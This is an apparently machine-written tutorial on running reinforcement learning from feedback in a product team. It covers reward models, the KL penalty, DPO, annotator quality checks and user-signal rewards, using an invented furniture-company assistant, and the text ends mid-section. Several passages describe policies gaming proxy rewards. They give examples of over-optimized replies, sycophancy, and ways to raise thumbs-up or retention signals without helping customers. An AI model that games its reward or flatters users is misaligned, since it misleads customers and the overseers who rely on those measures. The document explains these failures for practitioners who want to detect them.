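# Running reinforcement learning from feedback in a product team: preference data, reward models, drift and evaluation

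## How reinforcement learning from feedback works and what a product team has to run

Reinforcement learning from feedback tunes a language model towards the responses that people prefer. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model. When the comparisons come from people, practitioners call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

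A team needs reinforcement learning from feedback when it cannot write down what a good answer is. Most machine learning starts from a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an output is. An invented online furniture company, for example, has an assistant that answers customers' messages about deliveries, returns and refunds. The staff can name the qualities of a good reply (accurate, short, polite, within company policy), but nobody can say how much politeness makes up for a missing detail. They can, however, compare two replies and usually agree on the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert says a core intuition for why this data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The comparison carries information even if both replies are wrong.

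The gain can be large. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Annotators preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Developers have since added many stages, but the basic order of the steps still explains what a product team has to run.

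### From example replies to a reward model

The team starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for their project and used roughly 13,000 prompts (the texts the model responds to) at this stage. The fine-tuned model becomes the first version of the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are responses. The team also keeps a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model.

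Next the team collects preference pairs. Suppose a customer of the furniture company wants to return a sofa after 35 days, but company policy allows only 30. Reply A explains that the return period has ended and offers a repair under the warranty. Reply B apologises warmly and says that someone will look into it. The team pays annotators to label responses under written guidelines, and they choose A. The prompt, the two replies and the label make one preference pair.

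Ouyang and colleagues collected pairs faster by asking annotators to rank four to nine responses at once for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so no reward model could have matched every label. The responses should come from the current policy or a close predecessor, which makes the labels on-policy data. Lambert explains that models differ in their writing patterns, so labels on a closely related model's responses are more reliable for the tuning that follows.

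The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

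If reply A scores 1.4 and reply B scores 0.4, the difference is 1, and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a team cannot compare raw scores from two versions of its reward model.

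Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, where *w* marks the response that the annotator preferred and *l* the one that lost:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and changes the scores most where the reward model has the order wrong.

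The formula assumes that each response has a single underlying strength and that labels are noisy measurements of it. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that real preferences shift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model still compresses tone, accuracy, length and everything else into one number, which is a useful approximation but causes much of the trouble with the method.

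### Tuning the policy against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. This stage needs no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The objective is

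$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a response from the policy π, and π_ref the reference model. The expected reward, E[r(x,y)], is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. To estimate it, the team samples responses from the policy, takes the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy, subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and averages. The number β sets the price of that movement.

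*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The paper also restates a known result that the best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

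A team can work this out by hand for the sofa example. Suppose the reference model writes only reply A (20% of the time) and reply B (80%), and A scores 1 point higher.

| β | Probability of reply A after tuning | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

At β = 0.1 the policy gives reply A almost every time, which is good if the reward model's score for A is accurate but harmful if the score is too high.

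Training raises a score called the proxy reward, which may come from a reward model, a judge model (a language model that grades responses) or a user signal such as a thumbs-up. The team checks the proxy against the gold reward, the best available independent measure of true quality. For the furniture company, the gold reward might be the verdicts of senior support staff who compare new replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. These verdicts are slow, expensive and fallible, so the team doesn't train on them directly. It still needs them to detect over-optimization, the stage of tuning where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

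### Evaluation, release and the next round

Evaluation therefore needs evidence from outside the training loop. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Their annotators preferred the largest tuned model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. A product team faces a harder comparison, because its new version has to beat the one already in service.

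OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on updates to ChatGPT: offline test sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations, and then a small A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had done well offline and in the A/B test, so a team can run all these checks and still miss a serious fault. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent for complaints such as late delivery and poor food quality. Its developers compare each version only with the version already in use during the same period, because the mix of traffic and the operating conditions change over time.

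Conversations with the released model supply the next round of feedback. Rounds vary greatly in length. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how support staff at Airbnb chose between two suggested replies while serving customers. This cut the time needed to update the models from three months, with offline labelling, to weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours at the coding company Cursor, which turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs regression tests and deploys the result. Cursor can work this fast because users react to a suggested edit within an hour, so a company that waits for annotators to read refund correspondence cannot match it.

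### Ways to do without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The table above confirms it. At β = 1, reply A went from 20% to 40.5% and reply B from 80% to 59.5%; the logarithms of those ratios are 0.70 and −0.30, and the difference is 1, the original gap in scores. DPO puts these quantities into the reward model's loss and trains the policy on the preference pairs directly:

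$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

In the DPO paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, agrees that DPO is far simpler but judges that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better. The Airbnb team used ORPO, a related method that also trains on preference pairs directly. A team using DPO or ORPO still needs labels, guidelines and release checks.

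A team can also replace the trained reward model with a judge model that grades against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scoring method, in which each criterion has a weight, negative for faults. Ignoring signs, the score is the total weight of the desired properties a response has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the furniture company assigns a weight of 3 to stating the return period correctly, 1 to offering an alternative and −4 to promising an exception that policy forbids. Reply A earns 8 of 8. Reply B earns 4 of 8 only because it promises nothing forbidden, and an empty reply would earn the same. A rubric score is still a proxy reward, but it can improve on a single overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a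 relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, over judges that gave one overall rating.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer or run tests, and the result serves as the reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimization. He also notes that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two models from 2026, dropped the KL penalty. The penalty remains standard with learned rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations include it as of 2026.

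Learned or judged rewards are still needed for tone, clarity, tact in refusing a request, level of detail, and whether an explanation suits the person who asked. Customer support mixes these with things a program can check, such as the amount of a refund. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) therefore uses a weighted sum as the training reward. Dialogue quality, policy compliance, correct tool use and a rubric score each have a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.2, and there is a penalty for length.

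### What the team maintains

The training run is a small part of the work. Most of the rest is upkeep:

| Item | What the team keeps | Why it needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preference pairs, with the date, the annotator, the guideline version and the policy version that wrote the responses | Old labels reflect old rules and the habits of older models |
| Guidelines | Instructions and worked examples for annotators | A change in the product can change which reply is right |
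| Reward model versions | Each version with its training data and test results | Scores from different versions share no common scale |
| Test sets | Prompts and pairs that never enter training | Overlap with the training data inflates results |
| Monitors | Reward, KL divergence and response length in training; complaints and repeat contacts after release | Faults often show in one measure while the others look healthy |
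| Release checks | Written conditions for release and a tested way back to the previous version | Pressure to ship is greatest when results are ambiguous |

The reward model is also a service that can fail during training. In *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), an e-commerce case, about 1.8% of requests to the reward model failed. The developers retried each failed request up to three times and assigned a neutral reward of 0 if it still failed.

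### One cycle at the furniture company

All the figures in this example are invented. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week. The team fine-tunes a model on 4,000 replies by experienced support staff, then draws 6,000 customer messages from the past month and removes personal details. It splits the messages by customer so that nobody's messages appear in both the training data and the test set, a precaution Ouyang and colleagues also took. The policy generates two replies to each message, and annotators choose between them. The team trains the reward model on 5,000 of the pairs. On the other 1,000, the model picks the same reply as the annotators 710 times. The team accepts it because the annotators agree with one another only about three times in four.

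Reinforcement learning then runs on 10,000 further messages, and the team saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, at intervals. The average proxy reward climbs from 0.2 at the start to 0.9 at step 600 and 1.3 at step 1,200. Senior support staff make 400 blind comparisons between each of these two checkpoints and the version in service. They prefer the step-600 replies in 59% of cases and the step-1,200 replies in 51%, so the gold reward is lower at the later checkpoint even though the proxy reward is higher. The step-1,200 replies are full of long apologies and options that do not apply to the customer. The team chooses the checkpoint from step 600.

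The candidate answers 243 of 250 test questions about returns and refunds correctly, compared with 241 for the current version. It passes the safety tests, and three support leads spend a day trying to make it fail. The team then runs an A/B test in which the candidate serves a tenth of customers for two weeks, about 4,000 conversations. Of these customers, 15.5% write again about the same problem within a week, compared with 18.0% for the old version. The team releases the new version to everyone and keeps the old one ready to restore.

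Two months later the company extends its return period to 45 days. The customer with the 35-day-old sofa may now send it back, but the reward model was trained on labels made under the old rule, so it still scores reply A above a reply that accepts the return. The team rewrites the guideline, collects new pairs on the released policy's replies, and trains a second version of the reward model.

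## Collecting preference labels from annotators and AI labelers

The furniture company needs several thousand preference pairs, labelled under the new 45-day return rule, to train the second version of its reward model. The team chooses the prompts, generates replies from the current policy, writes the guidelines, decides what form the labels will take, runs a small pilot and then collects labels in batches. The choices made at each step are hard to change later. For example, if the team finds a vague guideline in the fourth week, it may have to discard three weeks of labels.

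### Prompts, replies and guidelines

A random sample of recent customer messages is a good starting point, because the reward model will score replies to messages like these. Many messages are routine, and both replies to a routine message are often acceptable, so the team can add prompts that resemble the ones its current reward model gets wrong, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The furniture company might draw a quarter of its training prompts from messages about returns, where the rule has changed. The test set should stay a random sample so that its results reflect the messages customers usually send.

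The responses should come from the current policy, and the two in a pair should differ in a way that matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found many pairs in public data where the user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Their annotators could not say which was better, so the team discarded such pairs. Late in the project they concluded that it might have been better to have a language model describe how the two responses differed, then label the pairs with a clear difference.

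Guidelines need worked examples. Annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset of rated responses, received a definition of each quality, criteria for every rating level and annotated examples. But too much detail can do harm. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the case of researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their annotators agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. Kraus and Kroll advise relying on people's ordinary understanding of concepts that are hard to define. The furniture company should therefore spell out the return period and leave "polite" undefined.

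Annotators also need a way to check a reply's claims. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with the same annotators on three similar sets of pairs, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on public benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. A description of the task and a guideline for each pair brought the gain to 1.1, and access to search engines and language models brought it to 3.2. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the larger gains are convincing. The furniture company can do the equivalent by showing annotators the order record and the current returns policy.

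### The form of the label

An annotator can compare two replies or rate each one, say from 1 to 5. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Separate ratings for accuracy and tone help explain why a reply lost. But ratings require every annotator to mean the same thing by a 4, and a strict annotator and a lenient one can agree on every comparison while giving quite different numbers. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank several replies at once, which is faster but requires keeping several texts in mind, so it suits short replies best.

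A graded comparison also records how much better one reply is. A typical five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice because it has no midpoint, and then discarded the grades in training.

The grades are useful even to a team that trains on the plain choice, because they indicate which labels to trust. In a study of responses that draw on a user's history, described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. With only 75 comparisons, part of that gap could be chance. The researchers used only the "much better" labels to test their models.

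One reason to allow ties is that an annotator who must choose between two nearly equal replies produces a label with little information, and the usual loss gives that label the same weight as any other. But annotators may use ties to avoid careful reading, so the team should track how often each person chooses them.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models directly on seven-level labels that included ties. Their method learns from the data how large a difference in score corresponds to each level. In one comparison, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, against 433 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It was less consistently better than simpler ways of using the grades, one of which did better on RewardBench in three of six combinations of model and dataset. For the furniture company, a five-point scale with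 a tie takes little more effort than a plain choice and leaves it able to use any of these methods.

### From pilot to weekly batches

In a pilot, several annotators label the same small set of pairs, perhaps 200, and the team reads every disagreement. Kraus and Kroll suggest asking whether each disagreement comes from the design of the task, an ambiguity in the instructions or a real difference of judgement. They also recommend giving annotators practice rounds with feedback and keeping tasks short, because tired annotators make more mistakes.

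Some teams add an entry test. Annotators for *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. But an annotator who judges 80% of pairs correctly on average would still fail 37% of the time, so a team with few candidates should use more questions or allow a second attempt.

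Most product teams buy their labels from a vendor. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical small contract, costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by week four or five.

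That timetable works only if the training and evaluation code is ready before the first delivery. Otherwise the buyer can't tell the vendor what to change, and the labels become outdated while the team catches up. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that, in the last weeks, are still collecting preferences on responses from models they have little confidence in. Postponing is difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account of a fast-moving market, so the price and timetable are only examples.

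The furniture company can follow the same schedule on a smaller scale. It might order 1,000 labeled pairs a week for six weeks, treat the first week as calibration, and retrain the reward model after each batch to see whether accuracy on a fixed test set is still rising.

### Checking the annotators' work

The most direct check is to have several people label the same pair. Raw agreement can mislead because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. If the order of the replies is random and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

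Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how models use remembered preferences, reports one check in which two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements. Chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, given how often each annotator used each label, so kappa was −0.01. Kraus and Kroll recommend Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, when there are more than two annotators and each sees only some of the items, as is usually the case with a vendor.

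*HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings of each response, kept the three that agreed most, and had people review every annotation at least twice. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Part of that rise is automatic, because dropping outlying ratings increases agreement even when the outliers were right.

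Seeded questions, which are pairs with a known answer that the team mixes into the ordinary work, cost less. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer should be nearly certain and that the question should look like all the others. They take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident as candidates, and suggest that experts make the final selection. The expert review is worth the time because a reward model can be confident for a bad reason, such as a response's length, and the seeded questions would then penalise annotators who read properly.

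The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred seeded questions. With 90 annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific, they compared their realistic seeded questions with a standard survey check, which tells the participant which option to select. Results on the realistic questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than results on the standard check.

Pairs used to check annotators need an answer that is certain, because checks on ordinary pairs reveal very little. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer reply A. A careful annotator and a careful expert then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while an annotator who clicks at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that on three of four public datasets an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under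 favourable assumptions.

They propose giving each annotator some pairs twice. In their model, an annotator reads carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses, and the chance of the same answer both times is

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ is the chance that even a careful reader's second answer amounts to a fresh guess. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who always reads carefully repeats 95% of answers, and one who does so 80% of the time repeats 86%. The method depends on δ being small. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a δ of 0.64 even if every participant had read carefully. A team should first measure how often its own senior staff repeat themselves, and compare annotators with that figure. Repeated pairs also fail to catch an annotator who always picks the longer reply, since that habit is perfectly consistent.

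Both papers also cover how to pay annotators for quality. The simplest contract adds a fixed bonus for passing the checks. Annotators can then lower their effort until they only just expect to pass, which makes extra checks less useful than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the mathematical model, the loss from not being able to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If the bonus instead rises steadily with the measured score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4 under the fixed bonus and 4 under the rising one. These rates are theoretical, but they favour paying for each additional correct check over setting a single pass mark.

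### Careless error and real disagreement

An annotator may disagree with the majority because they misread a reply or because they prefer a different one. The usual training loss treats both as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences over style. For instance, if a customer writes only that a table has arrived and is disappointing, one careful annotator may prefer the reply that asks what is wrong, while another prefers the reply that explains how to return it.

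How much disagreement to expect depends on the question. Any disagreement about whether the return period is 45 days is a mistake, because that question has one answer, while whether an apology sounds sincere depends on the reader. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing disagreement that comes from mistakes and recording disagreement that comes from differences between readers, because the latter contains information about the people who will use the product.

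*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from variation with a pattern. A team can look for the pattern:

- If one annotator fails seeded questions and contradicts earlier answers, carelessness is the likely cause. The team removes those labels and retrains or replaces the annotator.
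- If everyone disagrees on the same few prompts, the prompts are probably ambiguous, and the team can mark these pairs as ties or leave them out.
- If annotators are individually consistent but fall into two camps, the company has a decision to make. It might rule that replies about damaged goods should offer a replacement before a refund, and add that to the guidelines.

Leaving a disagreement between two camps of annotators unresolved can damage the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found in early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, that reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format. Annotators' standards can also shift over months, which is one reason to record the date of every label.

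### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Disagreement also puts a ceiling on the accuracy that any reward model can reach on a test set. Suppose two annotators label independently, and each matches the underlying preference with probability *r*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *A* is

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

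If two annotators agree 70% of the time, the chance *r* that each one is right is (1 + √0.4) / 2, or about 82%. A perfect reward model always picks the truly preferred reply, so it matches a single annotator's label only when that annotator was right, which is about 82% of the time.

| Agreement between two annotators | Highest accuracy against single labels |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
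| 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

The same reasoning gives an estimate of a reward model's true accuracy from its measured accuracy. A model that identifies the underlying preference with probability *m* matches a single label with probability *mr* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). The furniture company's first reward model matched 71% of test labels, and the company's annotators agreed about 75% of the time, so *r* is 85% and *m* is about 80%. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on grading travel plans, applies a three-label version of this formula. Human agreement of 71.7% implied that each rater was right 83.9% of the time, and the correction raised the model's agreement from 60.3% to 68.9%.

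However, 82% is the highest possible ceiling when annotators agree 70% of the time, because the formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators instead all agreed on 40% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but a perfect reward model would also match only 70% of their labels. The true ceiling lies between 70% and 82%.

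Repeated labels help to estimate the ceiling on measured accuracy. For *TASTE* (2026), a graphic design dataset, five raters judged each pair, and on average a rater sided with the majority 74.1% of the time. The developers treat any accuracy above 78% on their data as a probable sign that test pairs have leaked into training, and they recommend reporting accuracy separately for close and lopsided votes. Repeated labels also raise the ceiling. If all pairs are equally difficult and one annotator is right 82% of the time, the majority of three is right 91% of the time. A team that can afford repeated labels for only some of its pairs should use them for the test set.

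### What the noise estimates for public datasets measure

Public datasets are cheaper than new labels, but their quality varies. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of faulty labels in five of them:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
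| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. The noise estimate is the fraction of samples flagged. A flagged label may still be correct, because the classifier can be wrong.

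The researchers also model labels for single responses instead of pairs. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred, so the better of two poor responses can have a "preferred" label that looks wrong when a classifier evaluates that response alone. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that annotators chose wrongly in two out of five comparisons. The 48% for SHP is close to what a classifier would produce if its predictions were unrelated to the labels.

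Pan and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF's ratings of harm severity, and Cleanlab flagged very few samples. But Liu, Wang and colleagues found that most preferences between responses in PKU data were close to an even split. HelpSteer's low figure does fit its careful annotation, in which about 200 annotators followed detailed guidelines and every annotation had at least two human reviews. The estimates are a reasonable guide to which dataset to inspect first, but a team would learn more from reading a hundred flagged samples.

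### AI labelers and mixed curation

A language model can label pairs more consistently than a person, and for a small fraction of the cost. In a check on 300 samples for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of pairs, people and language models agreed on roughly 80% to 90%, and language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The ceiling formula assumes independent errors, so it would overstate the models' reliability.

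Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined human and AI labels on a large scale. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and curated them in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain.
2. Trained annotators, fewer than 20 in all, verified some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions, search engines and language models. The annotators made the final decision.
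3. Several language models labelled other pairs by vote. They saw the two responses in random order, together with similar pairs that people had verified.
4. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs to label in the next round.

The second stage used no human annotators. The team trained another reward model only on the human-verified labels. They then filtered the remaining pairs using this model, the best model from the first stage and the AI labelers, and kept about 26 million pairs.

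To compare ways of labelling, the researchers labelled the human-verified pairs again and counted how often each method reproduced the original label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

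The people who wrote the original labels could use language models, so those labels favour methods that resemble that procedure. The table is stronger evidence that AI labelers can learn to follow a particular set of human decisions than that they judge better than people.

In the first round, curation by language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human curation improved it by 2.3. Adding similar verified pairs to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone. In a separate test, 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier model. Adding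 discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, though the researchers did not check this pool closely. The AI labelers were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the 0.1-point gain from AI curation alone is probably out of date.

Human labelling took about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so a company should expect to spend more. The paper's planning figures are $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for an AI-labelled one and $0.01 for one that passes through the automatic filter. At those prices, $50,000 buys a combined 50,000 human-verified pairs, 300,000 AI-labelled pairs and a million filtered ones.

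The furniture company has no public collection of refund conversations to filter, so only the first stage applies to it. Its annotators could verify 1,000 pairs. A language model could then label 10,000 more, with similar verified pairs in its prompt, and the annotators could check a random 300 of those. If the annotators agree with the model on the 300 clearly less often than two annotators agree with each other, the AI labels are not ready for training.

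### Biases that labels carry

Even careful, consistent annotators can favour the wrong things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several known biases, including preferences for responses that are longer, use certain formatting, open well, or agree with or flatter the user (sycophancy). Lambert notes that remedies vary widely in how well they work.

Length and formatting biases are the easiest to detect, and a guideline can address both. The furniture company can tell annotators that options which don't apply to the customer make a reply worse, and can display both replies as the customer would see them. To discourage annotators from choosing a reply for its good opening, it can ask them to note the difference that decided their choice, which is hard to do after reading only the first line.

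Sycophancy is harder to reduce, because annotators like agreement for the same reasons that customers do. If a customer insists that a sofa bought 60 days ago still qualifies for a return, the guideline can require annotators to check the order record. But annotators have no record to check when a customer calls a delivery driver rude. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses to it. Paid annotators can at least judge replies to other people's messages, whereas a product user who gives a thumbs-up is always judging a reply to their own.

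The team can measure bias in the labels before training on them. Suppose annotators chose the longer reply in 64% of the first 1,000 pairs, and senior support staff chose it in 52% of the same pairs. This 12-point difference is much too large to be chance, and the reward model would learn the annotators' bias toward longer replies. The team should revise the guideline and relabel a sample before accepting the next batch.

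## Using product users' reactions and behaviour as the reward

Users of a product give unpaid feedback when they tap a thumbs-up, copy a paragraph into a document, keep a suggested edit or write again to complain. A team can train a reward model to predict these user signals and tune the policy against its predictions, or it can show the policy's responses to users and use their reactions directly as the reward.

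A reward model that predicts users' reactions and behaviour can score responses that no user has seen. The team can use it to score several replies to the same old message, and to compare a new version of the policy with the current one before releasing it. But the predictions contain errors, and tuning tends to favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. Training directly on what users do avoids prediction errors, but every reward then requires showing a response to a real user. Customers therefore see the policy's worse responses during training, and the team needs heavy traffic and a fast way to deploy new versions.

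### Choosing a signal

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta looked for a signal with enough volume, a clear meaning and a link to lasting satisfaction. They chose the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Their results suggest also testing whether the policy can raise the signal without serving users any better.

Many signals are too rare for a small company to use. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart. If the furniture company's 20,000 weekly conversations contain four replies each, and its customers react at the same rate, it will collect 80 hearts a week. It would need 24 years to collect the 100,000 that Meta trained on.

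Denser signals usually have a less certain meaning. The furniture company might compare its options like this, with invented volumes:

| Signal | Cases a week | What else could explain it | How the policy could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer taps thumbs-up | 300 | The customer was entitled to a refund and is pleased about the money | Promise exceptions, or ask for a rating |
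| Customer does not write again within a week | 16,400 | The customer gave up | Tell customers to phone instead |
| Customer completes the return that the reply explained | 1,000 | The customer already knew how | Steer people towards returns when a repair would do |

Han and colleagues used a regression on new users to test whether reactions were linked to lasting satisfaction. They counted a user as retained if the person was active again 8 to 14 days after their first day, and controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on that day. When the share of a user's messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher with thumbs-up and 7% lower with thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means 31.6% do.

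This link is weak support for training on hearts. People may tap hearts and come back because they like the chatbot, in which case getting them to tap more hearts would not bring anyone back. Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect would be small. The largest gain Meta later achieved raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, which, at the rate in the regression, would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

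### What silence means

Most users leave no signal, and the team has to decide what to make of them. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a signal such as copying a response as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^{*} \times T$$

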